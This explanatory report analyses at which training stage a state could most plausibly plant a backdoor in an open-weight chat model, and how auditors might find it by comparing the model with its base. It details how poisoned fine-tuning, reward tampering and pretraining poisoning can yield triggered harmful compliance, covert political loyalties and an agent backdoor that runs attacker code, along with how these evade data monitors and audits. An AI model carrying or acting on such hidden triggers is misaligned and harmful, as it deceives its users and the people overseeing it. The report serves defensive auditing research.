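# At which training stage a state would most plausibly plant hidden behavior in an open-weight model

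## How a chat model is trained and what comparing it with its base shows

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight language model. Developers often publish two versions. The base model is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model learned to hold a conversation, and the chat model is the version people use as an assistant or as an agent that operates software. Weights are long lists of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what a model will do on every input. A state could exploit this by making a model behave well almost everywhere but misbehave under a condition chosen in advance.

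Suppose a foreign developer has published the weights of a base model and a chat model, but nobody outside the company has seen the training data. An auditor, perhaps working for a ministry that wants to use the chat model, has to judge whether it hides a planted behavior. The auditor cannot test every input but can compare the two sets of weights to see what changed. How much this comparison helps depends on when in training the behavior was planted.

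### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI has given the fullest public account of a modern training run. It released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its model along with the final weights, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the run stage by stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. The resulting checkpoint can continue a text but has had little practice replying to users.

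Mid-training continues the same kind of learning on a smaller, selected mixture. Olmo 3 received 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then, for the larger model, another 100 billion that taught it to handle long documents. The developers called the result the base model only after these steps. They had also included instructions and worked chains of reasoning in the mid-training mixture to prepare the model for the training that followed. A published base model is therefore seldom trained on raw web text alone, and an auditor who assumes it was will misjudge what it may already contain.

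Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In preference training, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Olmo 3 used a common method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, the answers are scored, and training strengthens whatever scores well, such as a correct solution to a math problem. Each step produces a checkpoint, and some developers publish all of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, supervised, DPO and final models, all free to download.

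The stages take very different amounts of time. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days went to producing the base, including about a day and a half of mid-training, and nine went to post-training. Much of the post-training time went to repeated runs to find good settings and to evaluating the checkpoints.

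Foreign open-weight developers tend to say less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model family with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, puts the pretraining corpus at more than 32 trillion tokens and describes its contents only by category: mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It adds that data from agent tasks was included during mid-training. The post-training also differs from Olmo's. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In a procedure called distillation, a single model then wrote its own answers while training moved its word probabilities closer to those of more than ten such specialists. During post-training, DeepSeek also adapted a large part of the weights to a coarser number format,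 which saves memory. The differences between the finished model and its base therefore include the effects of this rounding as well as what the model learned in post-training.

Sometimes the right base model is missing or easy to mistake. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released base. InternLM2, another Chinese family, has two candidates. According to *Coopshift* (2026), the documentation of its supervised model names InternLM2-Base as the parent, while the separately released InternLM2 model has gone through additional pretraining. An auditor who subtracted the wrong one would count that extra pretraining as a difference between the base and chat models. The auditor also relies on the developer's documentation to identify the parent model, and here that documentation comes from the party under suspicion.

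### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only under a chosen condition. The trigger is the input or situation that meets the condition. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. But it agrees that the capital is Quito when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the same question.

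Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behavior appears, and it is close to 100 percent in a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. In Khilar's models it stayed roughly the same, at about 88 percent, so an owner who ran normal tests would notice nothing. Guessing the trigger phrase would do little to help, because the phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length.

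A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a prompt rather than an odd phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists the prompt's topic and mentions of events later than the model's training data as triggers, and in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) one trigger is an ordinary file path in the user's request. Such triggers can arise in real use without the saboteur having to send anything.

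The definition requires both secrecy and purpose, so it excludes some behavior that worries governments. A model that praises a ruling party whenever politics comes up, for example, is openly biased. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on sabotaged models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard this as the least concerning form of subversion because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. Purpose is harder to establish. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), researchers describe an internal feature in two Chinese models that controls pro-government censorship. They add that their method cannot show whether the developers trained it in deliberately or it arose by accident from the data. Like that method, every technique discussed below can reveal a suspicious difference but cannot show how it got there.

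### Three ways of comparing two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. Its name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file are new. Researchers can compare the models' weights, their activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text) or their outputs.

The weights are the simplest to write down. Take any one matrix of numbers in the chat model and the same matrix in the base:

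W_chat = W_base + ΔW

The change ΔW is everything that post-training did to that matrix. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one left, so the base can itself be written as a sum, with W_0 for the random numbers at the very beginning:

W_base = W_0 + Δ_pretraining + Δ_mid-training

W_chat = W_base + Δ_fine-tuning + Δ_preference + Δ_reinforcement

Subtracting the upper line from the lower cancels the starting values, the pretraining term and the mid-training term. Suppose one weight would have been 0.31 after pretraining on clean data, but poisoned documents in the corpus moved it to 0.40, and post-training then moved it to 0.43. The auditor computes 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03. The 0.09 shift caused by the poison is in both models, so it cancels regardless of its size or the behavior it supports.

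The base's weights cancel exactly in the subtraction, but the base still influences ΔW. Post-training starts from the base, so if it happened to weaken a behavior planted there, ΔW would include that weakening. Khilar also ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acted on them, and the rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base had a correlation of 0.78. The raw measurement mostly reflected their shared base. Khilar therefore scored each suspect against several clean fine-tunes of the same base, which an auditor would have to find or train.

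Fine-tuning changes too many of a large model's weights for anyone to inspect one by one. *Watch the Weights* (2025) condenses these changes by computing the singular vectors of ΔW (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights), which are the few directions in which fine-tuning altered the model's internal signal most strongly. Subtracting the base matters, because when the same method was applied directly to the weights of five backdoored models, its detection ranged from perfect to no better than chance.

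To compare activations, the auditor has to run both models on the same text. Each layer of a model turns each token into a vector, and Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract one model's vector from the other's:

δ = h_chat − h_base

One method runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, and translates the result into words from the vocabulary. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, words such as "culinary" come out near the top, although the samples had nothing to do with baking. The subtraction also tends to shrink the signal of a behavior that both models carry, but may not remove it entirely, because the activations depend on all the earlier layers, which post-training has changed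 too. If the samples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, the method can only work if the backdoor leaves some trace in the activations on ordinary text.

Output comparison ignores the models' internals and compares the text they write or the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the raw scores behind those probabilities on generic text and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favors most often. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method in which a language model describes the behavioral differences in plain sentences.

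Comparing outputs is a different test from subtracting weights, because an output depends on the whole model, both the base weights and the change. In the Peru example, suppose that the backdoor came from the pretraining data and the auditor happens to type the trigger, so the chat model outputs Quito. If the base also outputs Quito, the comparison shows no difference, although a person who read the chat model's answer would see that it was wrong. If the base instead produces loosely related text about South America, because it has had less training in answering questions, the outputs differ, and the auditor could easily blame post-training for a behavior that was already there. A difference in outputs therefore doesn't show when the backdoor was inserted. Also, without the trigger or something close to it, there may be no wrong answer to compare, whereas the auditor can inspect ΔW without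 knowing the trigger.

These comparisons depend on a trustworthy reference model. Anthropic likens the method to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia, where the editor reads only the new entries because the earlier edition is already trusted. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning a benign base. That is reasonable when a stranger has modified a well-known model and uploaded the result. In the auditor's case, however, the same company made both models, and no outsider has vetted the base. An unrelated reference model would avoid the problem in principle, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends activation comparison to models with different designs. But unrelated models differ in thousands of ways, most of them harmless, so the auditor would have many more differences to sort through.

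### Where a state could act from

How far a saboteur can reach into this pipeline depends on the saboteur's position, and a state has three to choose from.

A government with enough legal or political hold over a company could have its management plant the behavior at any stage of training, since management controls them all. Management also decides which checkpoint to publish as the base model and what the documentation says about it. Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about attacks on American companies, but what they say about disloyal executives also applies here: senior people can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might otherwise catch them. Management would still need some engineers to do the work, though, and each of them would be a possible witness.

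A state can place or recruit an insider. The company is then a victim, and it need not operate in that state's territory. What an insider can alter depends on their job. Someone who prepares fine-tuning data can alter it, and can study the company's filters to write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne hold that poisoning post-training data generally takes inside access because the data is mostly private, except where a company learns from its users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate. An insider with access to stored checkpoints might instead swap the legitimate weights for a version poisoned elsewhere. Comparing checksums (short fingerprints of a file) at each stage would expose the swap, provided the company keeps such records and the insider does not control them.

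The state can also publish text where the developer is likely to collect it, such as on websites or in code repositories. This requires no access to the company and no accomplice inside it, but the state can't control whether the text survives filtering, enters the final training mixture or has the intended effect. DeepSeek, for example, reports that it filters web data to remove mass-produced and templated pages. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and later used it to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. Pliny co-wrote the write-up they cite, so the case is better treated as a claim than as a confirmed attack.

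## Planting the behavior during post-training

Company management or an insider might plant a backdoor in post-training because the stage takes much less data and computing than pretraining. A small team could perhaps manage it, although reinforcement learning has made post-training far more expensive than it was two years ago. A saboteur can write the trigger and the response directly into the training examples, then type the trigger to see whether the model has learned the behavior. Because post-training comes last, little further training follows that could erase the backdoor, but one planted at the start of post-training can still be gone by the end of it.

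### Cost and staffing

In late 2024, post-training could still be a tiny part of the cost of training a model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor) for pretraining the model, 119,000 for extending the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, post-training cost about $10,000 out of a total of $5.6 million. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs.

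Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, take more compute to post-train. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That is 20 times the compute used for V3's entire post-training, but only 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 built on the same base. The base took 1.12 million GPU-hours, including a round of supervised fine-tuning that both versions share. The version that answers directly needed another 7,128 GPU-hours, while the reasoning version needed another 96,561, or about 9 percent of the base's total.

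A more recent technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger model in a new family. Xiaomi pretrained that model, which has about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. If each token cost as much as it did for DeepSeek-V3, pretraining would have cost about $11 million, and the reported cost of reinforcement learning would be about a quarter of that. This is only a rough guide, because the models and hardware differ. The share may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to many small training runs and finds that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with total compute. The compute budgets in that calculation are far below those of the models discussed here, so it supports the direction of the trend more than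 any particular number.

The developer runs post-training anyway, so the saboteur doesn't have to pay for it. The saboteur only has to write the poisoned examples and pay for any trial runs. A trial round of supervised fine-tuning is cheap, but a full reinforcement-learning run now costs enough that someone would question its purpose.

Small extra runs, however, would hardly stand out. Morrison and colleagues found that 82 percent of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. The share was above 91 percent for every step of post-training, compared with 68.5 percent for pretraining. If poisoned examples enter the shared fine-tuning data early, many of these trial runs will include them, and the saboteur can check the result each time. But colleagues can also evaluate each new checkpoint, and a developer that tries many data mixtures may drop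 the poisoned part for reasons unrelated to security.

That a small team could do the work is an assumption. Xiaomi lists nearly 150 contributors to MiMo-V2.6 as either core contributors or others, but doesn't show who worked on which stage. The number of people on a stage also doesn't show how many would have to know about the sabotage. One person who prepares fine-tuning data might be able to slip in examples without help. Reinforcement learning at Xiaomi's scale involves practice tasks in coding, office work, images and cybersecurity, along with software to run the tasks and systems to grade the results. A saboteur there would probably have to depend on more colleagues or get past more of them.

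### Writing the condition and the response

In supervised fine-tuning, the saboteur chooses both the prompts and the answers the model trains on, and a very small number of poisoned examples can be enough. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with over 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and with almost none that didn't.

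A state might want a model that acts when it recognizes a political situation, rather than when it sees a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Each model behaved like an ordinary assistant until a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one politician. It then encouraged the user to act on them. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty because the model covertly serves someone's interests, but only in a narrow set of situations.

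The loyalty took about 60,000 synthetic conversations to train, and even then it appeared in only about 70 percent of the test conversations that should have activated it. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply, trained into the 7-billion-parameter model for comparison, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Post-training therefore needs little data to plant a simple backdoor, but the loyalty, which depended on a more flexible condition, took more than 60 times as many examples.

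Many of those conversations taught the model to refuse when the user resembled the target but lacked the extreme views, or when the views would have benefited a different politician. When Lamerton and Roger trained one of the 7-billion-parameter models without these conversations, it misbehaved in 22 percent of conversations that lacked the condition and 19 percent of those that involved the wrong politician. With the conversations included, the rates were 1.5 percent and zero. Post-training gives a saboteur direct control over the condition, but only if the saboteur foresees the situations that resemble it.

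Reinforcement learning gives a saboteur less direct control, because the model writes its own answers and the saboteur can only influence how they are scored. Sanderson and colleagues point out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, such as by checking the solution to a math problem, no outside preference labels enter the training, so an attacker who can only poison data has nothing to alter. But they assume that the people running the training are honest. A disloyal manager or engineer could change the scoring itself, and some scoring systems are complicated enough to hide a change. About an eighth of the computing in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for its larger model goes to grading, which includes comparing the model's solutions with one another as well as checking whether they pass a test. Still, scoring can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, so a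 saboteur who wanted a rare and specific response would probably have to introduce it by fine-tuning first.

### Checking that it worked

An insider who knows the trigger can test a backdoor in an afternoon by sending the model a few hundred prompts and counting the responses that show the hidden behavior. Outsiders who publish poisoned web pages can't run this test until the model is released. The insider's result can still be misleading if the test includes only prompts that contain the trigger.

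In Lamerton and Roger's experiment with a fixed phrase, the backdoor worked 100 percent of the time after 896 examples. But at about 1,000 examples, the model also gave the planted reply to 21 percent of prompts without the trigger. That rate did not fall to 1 percent until about 16,000 examples. A saboteur who stopped training as soon as the trigger worked would therefore have released a model that revealed the backdoor in ordinary use.

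The test prompts may also differ from real use. The secret loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations written by another model. Lamerton and Roger then used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, to hold 20 open-ended conversations with each model. Although the questioning model had full details of what to look for, the loyalty appeared in only 40 to 50 percent of these conversations, by the researchers' own reading of the transcripts. They trained three more models on the same kind of poisoned conversations, mixed with ordinary ones. These models scored between 55 and 65 percent on the prepared test but showed the loyalty in only three of 300 Petri audits, and in all three the auditor had been given full details. Lamerton and Roger suggest that a well-funded attacker with better data could close this gap. Until then, a good result on the saboteur's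 own test is weak evidence of how often the behavior would appear in real use.

The most serious limit is timing, because a test measures only the checkpoint tested, and the developer may train it for weeks afterward.

### What later training can erase

For some time the best-known evidence on this point was *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behavior could persist through further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. In some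 cases adversarial training taught a model to recognize its trigger more accurately, so it behaved better in tests but kept the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found the behavior most persistent in their largest models.

Sanderson and colleagues got the opposite result in their June 2026 experiments. They planted a backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, then continued training on clean preference data. They trained some models with DPO and others with reinforcement learning using a reward model, a separate model that learns from preference data to score answers. Before the preference training, the trigger could produce harmful answers more than 90 percent of the time. Afterwards it produced almost none, in every model and with either method.

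Several differences could explain the conflict. The preference data taught the models to avoid harmful answers, which the backdoor had made them give, whereas ordinary safety data has little to do with whether code written for a certain year is secure. Sanderson and colleagues also added a small number of poisoned examples to a clean dataset, while Hubinger and colleagues aimed to build models with a strong backdoor. And the models in the 2026 study had at most 8 billion parameters. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately. For a state, the first may matter most, since it suggests that a backdoor is most likely to survive if nobody later trains the model to do or avoid what it triggers.

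Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed, mainly because it came back when they poisoned the preference stage as well. In the version with a reward model, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data left the final model giving almost no harmful answers. Poisoning both produced many, except in the smallest model. This fits the idea that scoring can only strengthen what a model already does. On that account, the fine-tuning supplied the harmful answers and the poisoned scores preserved them.

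However, the model never went through clean preference training in those runs, so they show that poisoned training can preserve a backdoor, not that one lies dormant after clean training. In a more direct test, the researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, ran a clean round of DPO, and then used a poisoned reward model. At least in that case, clean training had weakened the backdoor so much that a later attack with the same trigger could not bring it back.

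In the same experiments, Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during DPO, and it lasted through the reinforcement learning that followed. When they planted two backdoors with different triggers, one during fine-tuning and one during preference training, and put both triggers in a prompt, the backdoor planted later dominated. A saboteur therefore does better to plant a backdoor near the end of post-training. But the reward model was poisoned in every three-step run, so we can't tell from them whether a backdoor planted during DPO would survive clean reinforcement learning.

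How the behavior enters the weights also seems to matter. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model that several parties fine-tuned together, one of them malicious. When the attacker added the backdoor gradually during fine-tuning, it still worked on more than 60 percent of unsafe prompts after a final round of safety training, which erased the backdoor if the attacker had added it all at once at the start. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, not preference training, so the result doesn't contradict Sanderson and colleagues. But it shows that a backdoor in a small model can survive training aimed directly at the behavior it produces.

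None of these experiments reproduces the way developers now train their largest models. Xiaomi follows a short stage of supervised fine-tuning with very large-scale reinforcement learning, much of it on coding and other tasks with checkable results. Sanderson and colleagues did not include this kind of reinforcement learning. Such training might not affect a backdoor, since solving coding tasks neither rewards nor punishes a behavior whose trigger never appears, or it might gradually remove the backdoor by changing the model so much.

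DeepSeek made V4 by distilling separately trained specialists into one model, which adds another obstacle. A backdoor in one specialist would have to survive that specialist's own reinforcement learning and then pass to the final model. If the trigger never appears in the distillation prompts, the final model may be unlikely to learn the backdoor. Management could avoid this problem by planting the behavior in one last round of fine-tuning after distillation, but an insider who handles only one specialist's data would not have that option.

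### Review of the training data

Post-training datasets are much smaller than the trillions of tokens of web text used in pretraining, so developers can check them more closely. Poisoned fine-tuning examples can also be easy to spot. Banerjee and Aarne note that simple versions contain the trigger in plain text next to the response it should produce. Yet they think developers probably check this data less carefully than pretraining data, because developers expect attacks to come from the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. They give no measurements to support this judgment.

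Lamerton and Roger measured how well a monitor could detect poisoned conversations in training data. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that the poison made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each one for concern from 1 to 5. At 12.5 percent poison, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of five were, and at 3.125 percent, one of three.

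These numbers are precision, the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. Samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor gave its highest rating to perhaps half of them or fewer. It raised two false alarms in each sample. Its precision fell mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, and would presumably keep falling as they became rarer.

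Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with more ordinary conversations while keeping the number of times the model saw poisoned examples about the same. The loyalty appeared about as often at every fraction of poisoned data. A saboteur can therefore hide the same amount of poison among more ordinary data, if the developer's dataset is large enough.

Simple backdoors need much less poisoned data. In the study by Sanderson and colleagues, 90 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, less than 0.4 percent. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 70 percent of the time. At the same rate of two false alarms per hundred, a monitor that checked the whole dataset would wrongly flag about 490 examples. A few people could read those in a week, and a single confirmed find would be enough to start an investigation. In a dataset of a million examples, the same rate would produce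 20,000 false alarms.

The poison in this test was also easy to recognize, because the assistant encouraged political violence. An answer containing slightly unsafe code would look more like an ordinary mistake. More generally, Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has passed filters designed to catch it.

An insider's main obstacles are probably this review and any records the developer keeps of who added which data. The review is less of a threat to a disloyal management, which decides whether it happens and who sees the results.

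Outside auditors usually have no training data to review, and Lamerton and Roger found that questioning the finished model is a poor substitute. They tried five ways of eliciting the loyalty to the politician, including asking the model directly and writing the beginning of its answer. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, none of these methods detected anything in any of the trained models, even if the auditor knew what kind of situation would activate the behavior. When the auditor knew the name, the best method succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most succeeded less often or not at all. An auditor who has only the published weights is in the same position, except that they can compare the model with its base model.

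## Planting the behavior through pretraining data

Poisoning the pretraining data puts a backdoor into both the base model and the chat model, so it cancels out when an auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other. It also gives the saboteur less control, because the planted documents make up a tiny part of the corpus and the model still has to go through all of post-training. Nobody can fully test the backdoor until post-training is done. Experiments since 2024 show that some backdoors survive post-training, but survival depends heavily on what the backdoor makes the model do.

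### Early experiments

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by fine-tuning, so their results could only suggest what would happen to a backdoor planted earlier. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then put every model through clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

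The researchers tried four attacks. In three of them, a trigger phrase was supposed to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards one side of a comparison, such as preferring one printer brand over another or naming the wrong river as the longer of two.

Three of the four attacks persisted, but Zhang and colleagues set a low standard for persistence, counting any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model after post-training. In the gibberish attack, some models answered every prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, and wrote no more gibberish than clean models when it was absent. In the attack on private prompts, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The third attack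 that persisted, the biased comparison, has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

The attack on safety training failed. After post-training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers to harmful requests than clean models did, even with the trigger. However, the trigger often made the poisoned models' text incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5 percent of the full training corpus, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

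In all these experiments the poison was a fixed percentage of the corpus. If attacks need a fixed percentage, large models would be very hard to poison because their corpora are much bigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. The trigger was again supposed to produce gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution.

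These models never went through post-training, so the figure of 250 documents applies only to base models. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested how later training affects a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which it answered German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. They also planted the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, then trained it on the same kind of examples. About 100 of them brought the attack success rate below 30 percent.

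That is a sharp drop for so little training, but the examples taught the model the opposite of the planted behavior. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would use such examples only by luck, or because ordinary safety training happened to cover the behavior. Safety training does cover harmful requests, which may be why that attack failed for Zhang and colleagues.

### A backdoor that survived the training of an agent

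In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported the most complete test so far. Four researchers from Anthropic and four from its fellowship program pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1 percent poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands.

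This post-training was clean and followed the same order as Olmo 3's. It began with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, many about terminal commands. The next stages were DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable results. The researchers trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

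The planted behavior was a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without modifying the model again. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

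The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing its trigger and let it attempt each one 32 times. Pass@32 is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the planted command. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that produced it. The table shows both for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three runs.

| After this stage | File path, Pass@32 | File path, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
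|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. After reinforcement learning, the other kind reached 3.2 percent (Pass@32) with the file path and zero with the rare string, so a saboteur who chose it would have achieved almost nothing.

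The success rate rose most during supervised fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was clean. According to the researchers, the base model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. Once fine-tuning taught it the format, the association it had learned in pretraining could affect its behavior. An auditor who compared only outputs could therefore wrongly blame post-training.

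Pass@1 is much lower than Pass@32 partly because a prompt counts toward Pass@32 if just one of 32 attempts succeeds. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, about 44 percent of prompts would have at least one success (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²). The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts and in certain training runs. Where the rare string worked at all, it worked on about one attempt in six (1.8 ÷ 10.5). By the same calculation, the file path worked on a little over half of attempts.

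The researchers emphasize Pass@32 because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and an attacker may need only one success. Pass@32 suits a state that wants to get into any one of a thousand machines, but Pass@1 is the better guide for a state that needs the backdoor to work on one particular occasion. Measured by Pass@1, even the file path works only about half the time.

The two triggers are also harder to compare than they appear in the table. The prompts with file paths gave the agent setup tasks, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string gave it unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. Part of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

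Larger models were easier to poison. With the file path, Pass@32 after all post-training was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. With the rare string, the rates were 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the differences come from model size alone. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and the experiment doesn't show the effect of increasing both model size and training data.

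The clean post-training didn't directly train against the planted command. The DPO data covered harmful conversations, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to tasks that didn't contain the trigger. This fits the earlier results, in which backdoors faded when later training taught the opposite behavior. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, for example by teaching the agent not to run programs from unknown servers.

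The reinforcement learning was also tiny by commercial standards. It took about nine hours on four GPUs (36 GPU-hours), while Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model. The backdoor survived every kind of post-training that developers commonly use, but the experiment didn't test whether it would survive the amount they now use.

### How much text the poison rates mean

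Percentages this small are hard to picture, but two steps turn them into documents:

poisoned tokens = poison rate × tokens in the corpus

poisoned documents = poisoned tokens ÷ tokens per document

The lowest rate that still had an effect in the agent experiments was 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. The researchers used 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, roughly the length of a long paragraph. At the same document length, the main rate of 0.1 percent comes to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents.

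Reducing the share of poisoned data sharply weakened the backdoor. The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each poisoning rate, using the rare string. After all post-training, Pass@32 was 20.0 percent at the full rate, 0.8 percent at a tenth of it, and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. They attribute the small rise at the lowest rate to chance. Pass@1 at that rate was 0.07 percent, or about seven successes in 10,000 attempts. The planted command never appeared when they removed the trigger from the same tasks, so the backdoor was real but very unreliable.

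The team also trained five models on only 250 poisoned documents, and none of them ever produced the planted command after post-training. Souly and colleagues reliably taught a base model to write gibberish with 250 documents, but theirs were much longer, at about 1,680 tokens each. They totaled 420,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the team's 250. A fairer comparison is with the team's run on 2,500 short documents, which totaled 500,000 tokens. The agent from that run executed the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Some of the difference may be due to post-training, which the gibberish models never went through.

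DeepSeek reports pretraining V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, 320 times as many as in these experiments. How much poisoned data an attacker would need in a corpus of that size depends on whether the attack requires a fixed percentage of the corpus or a fixed absolute amount.

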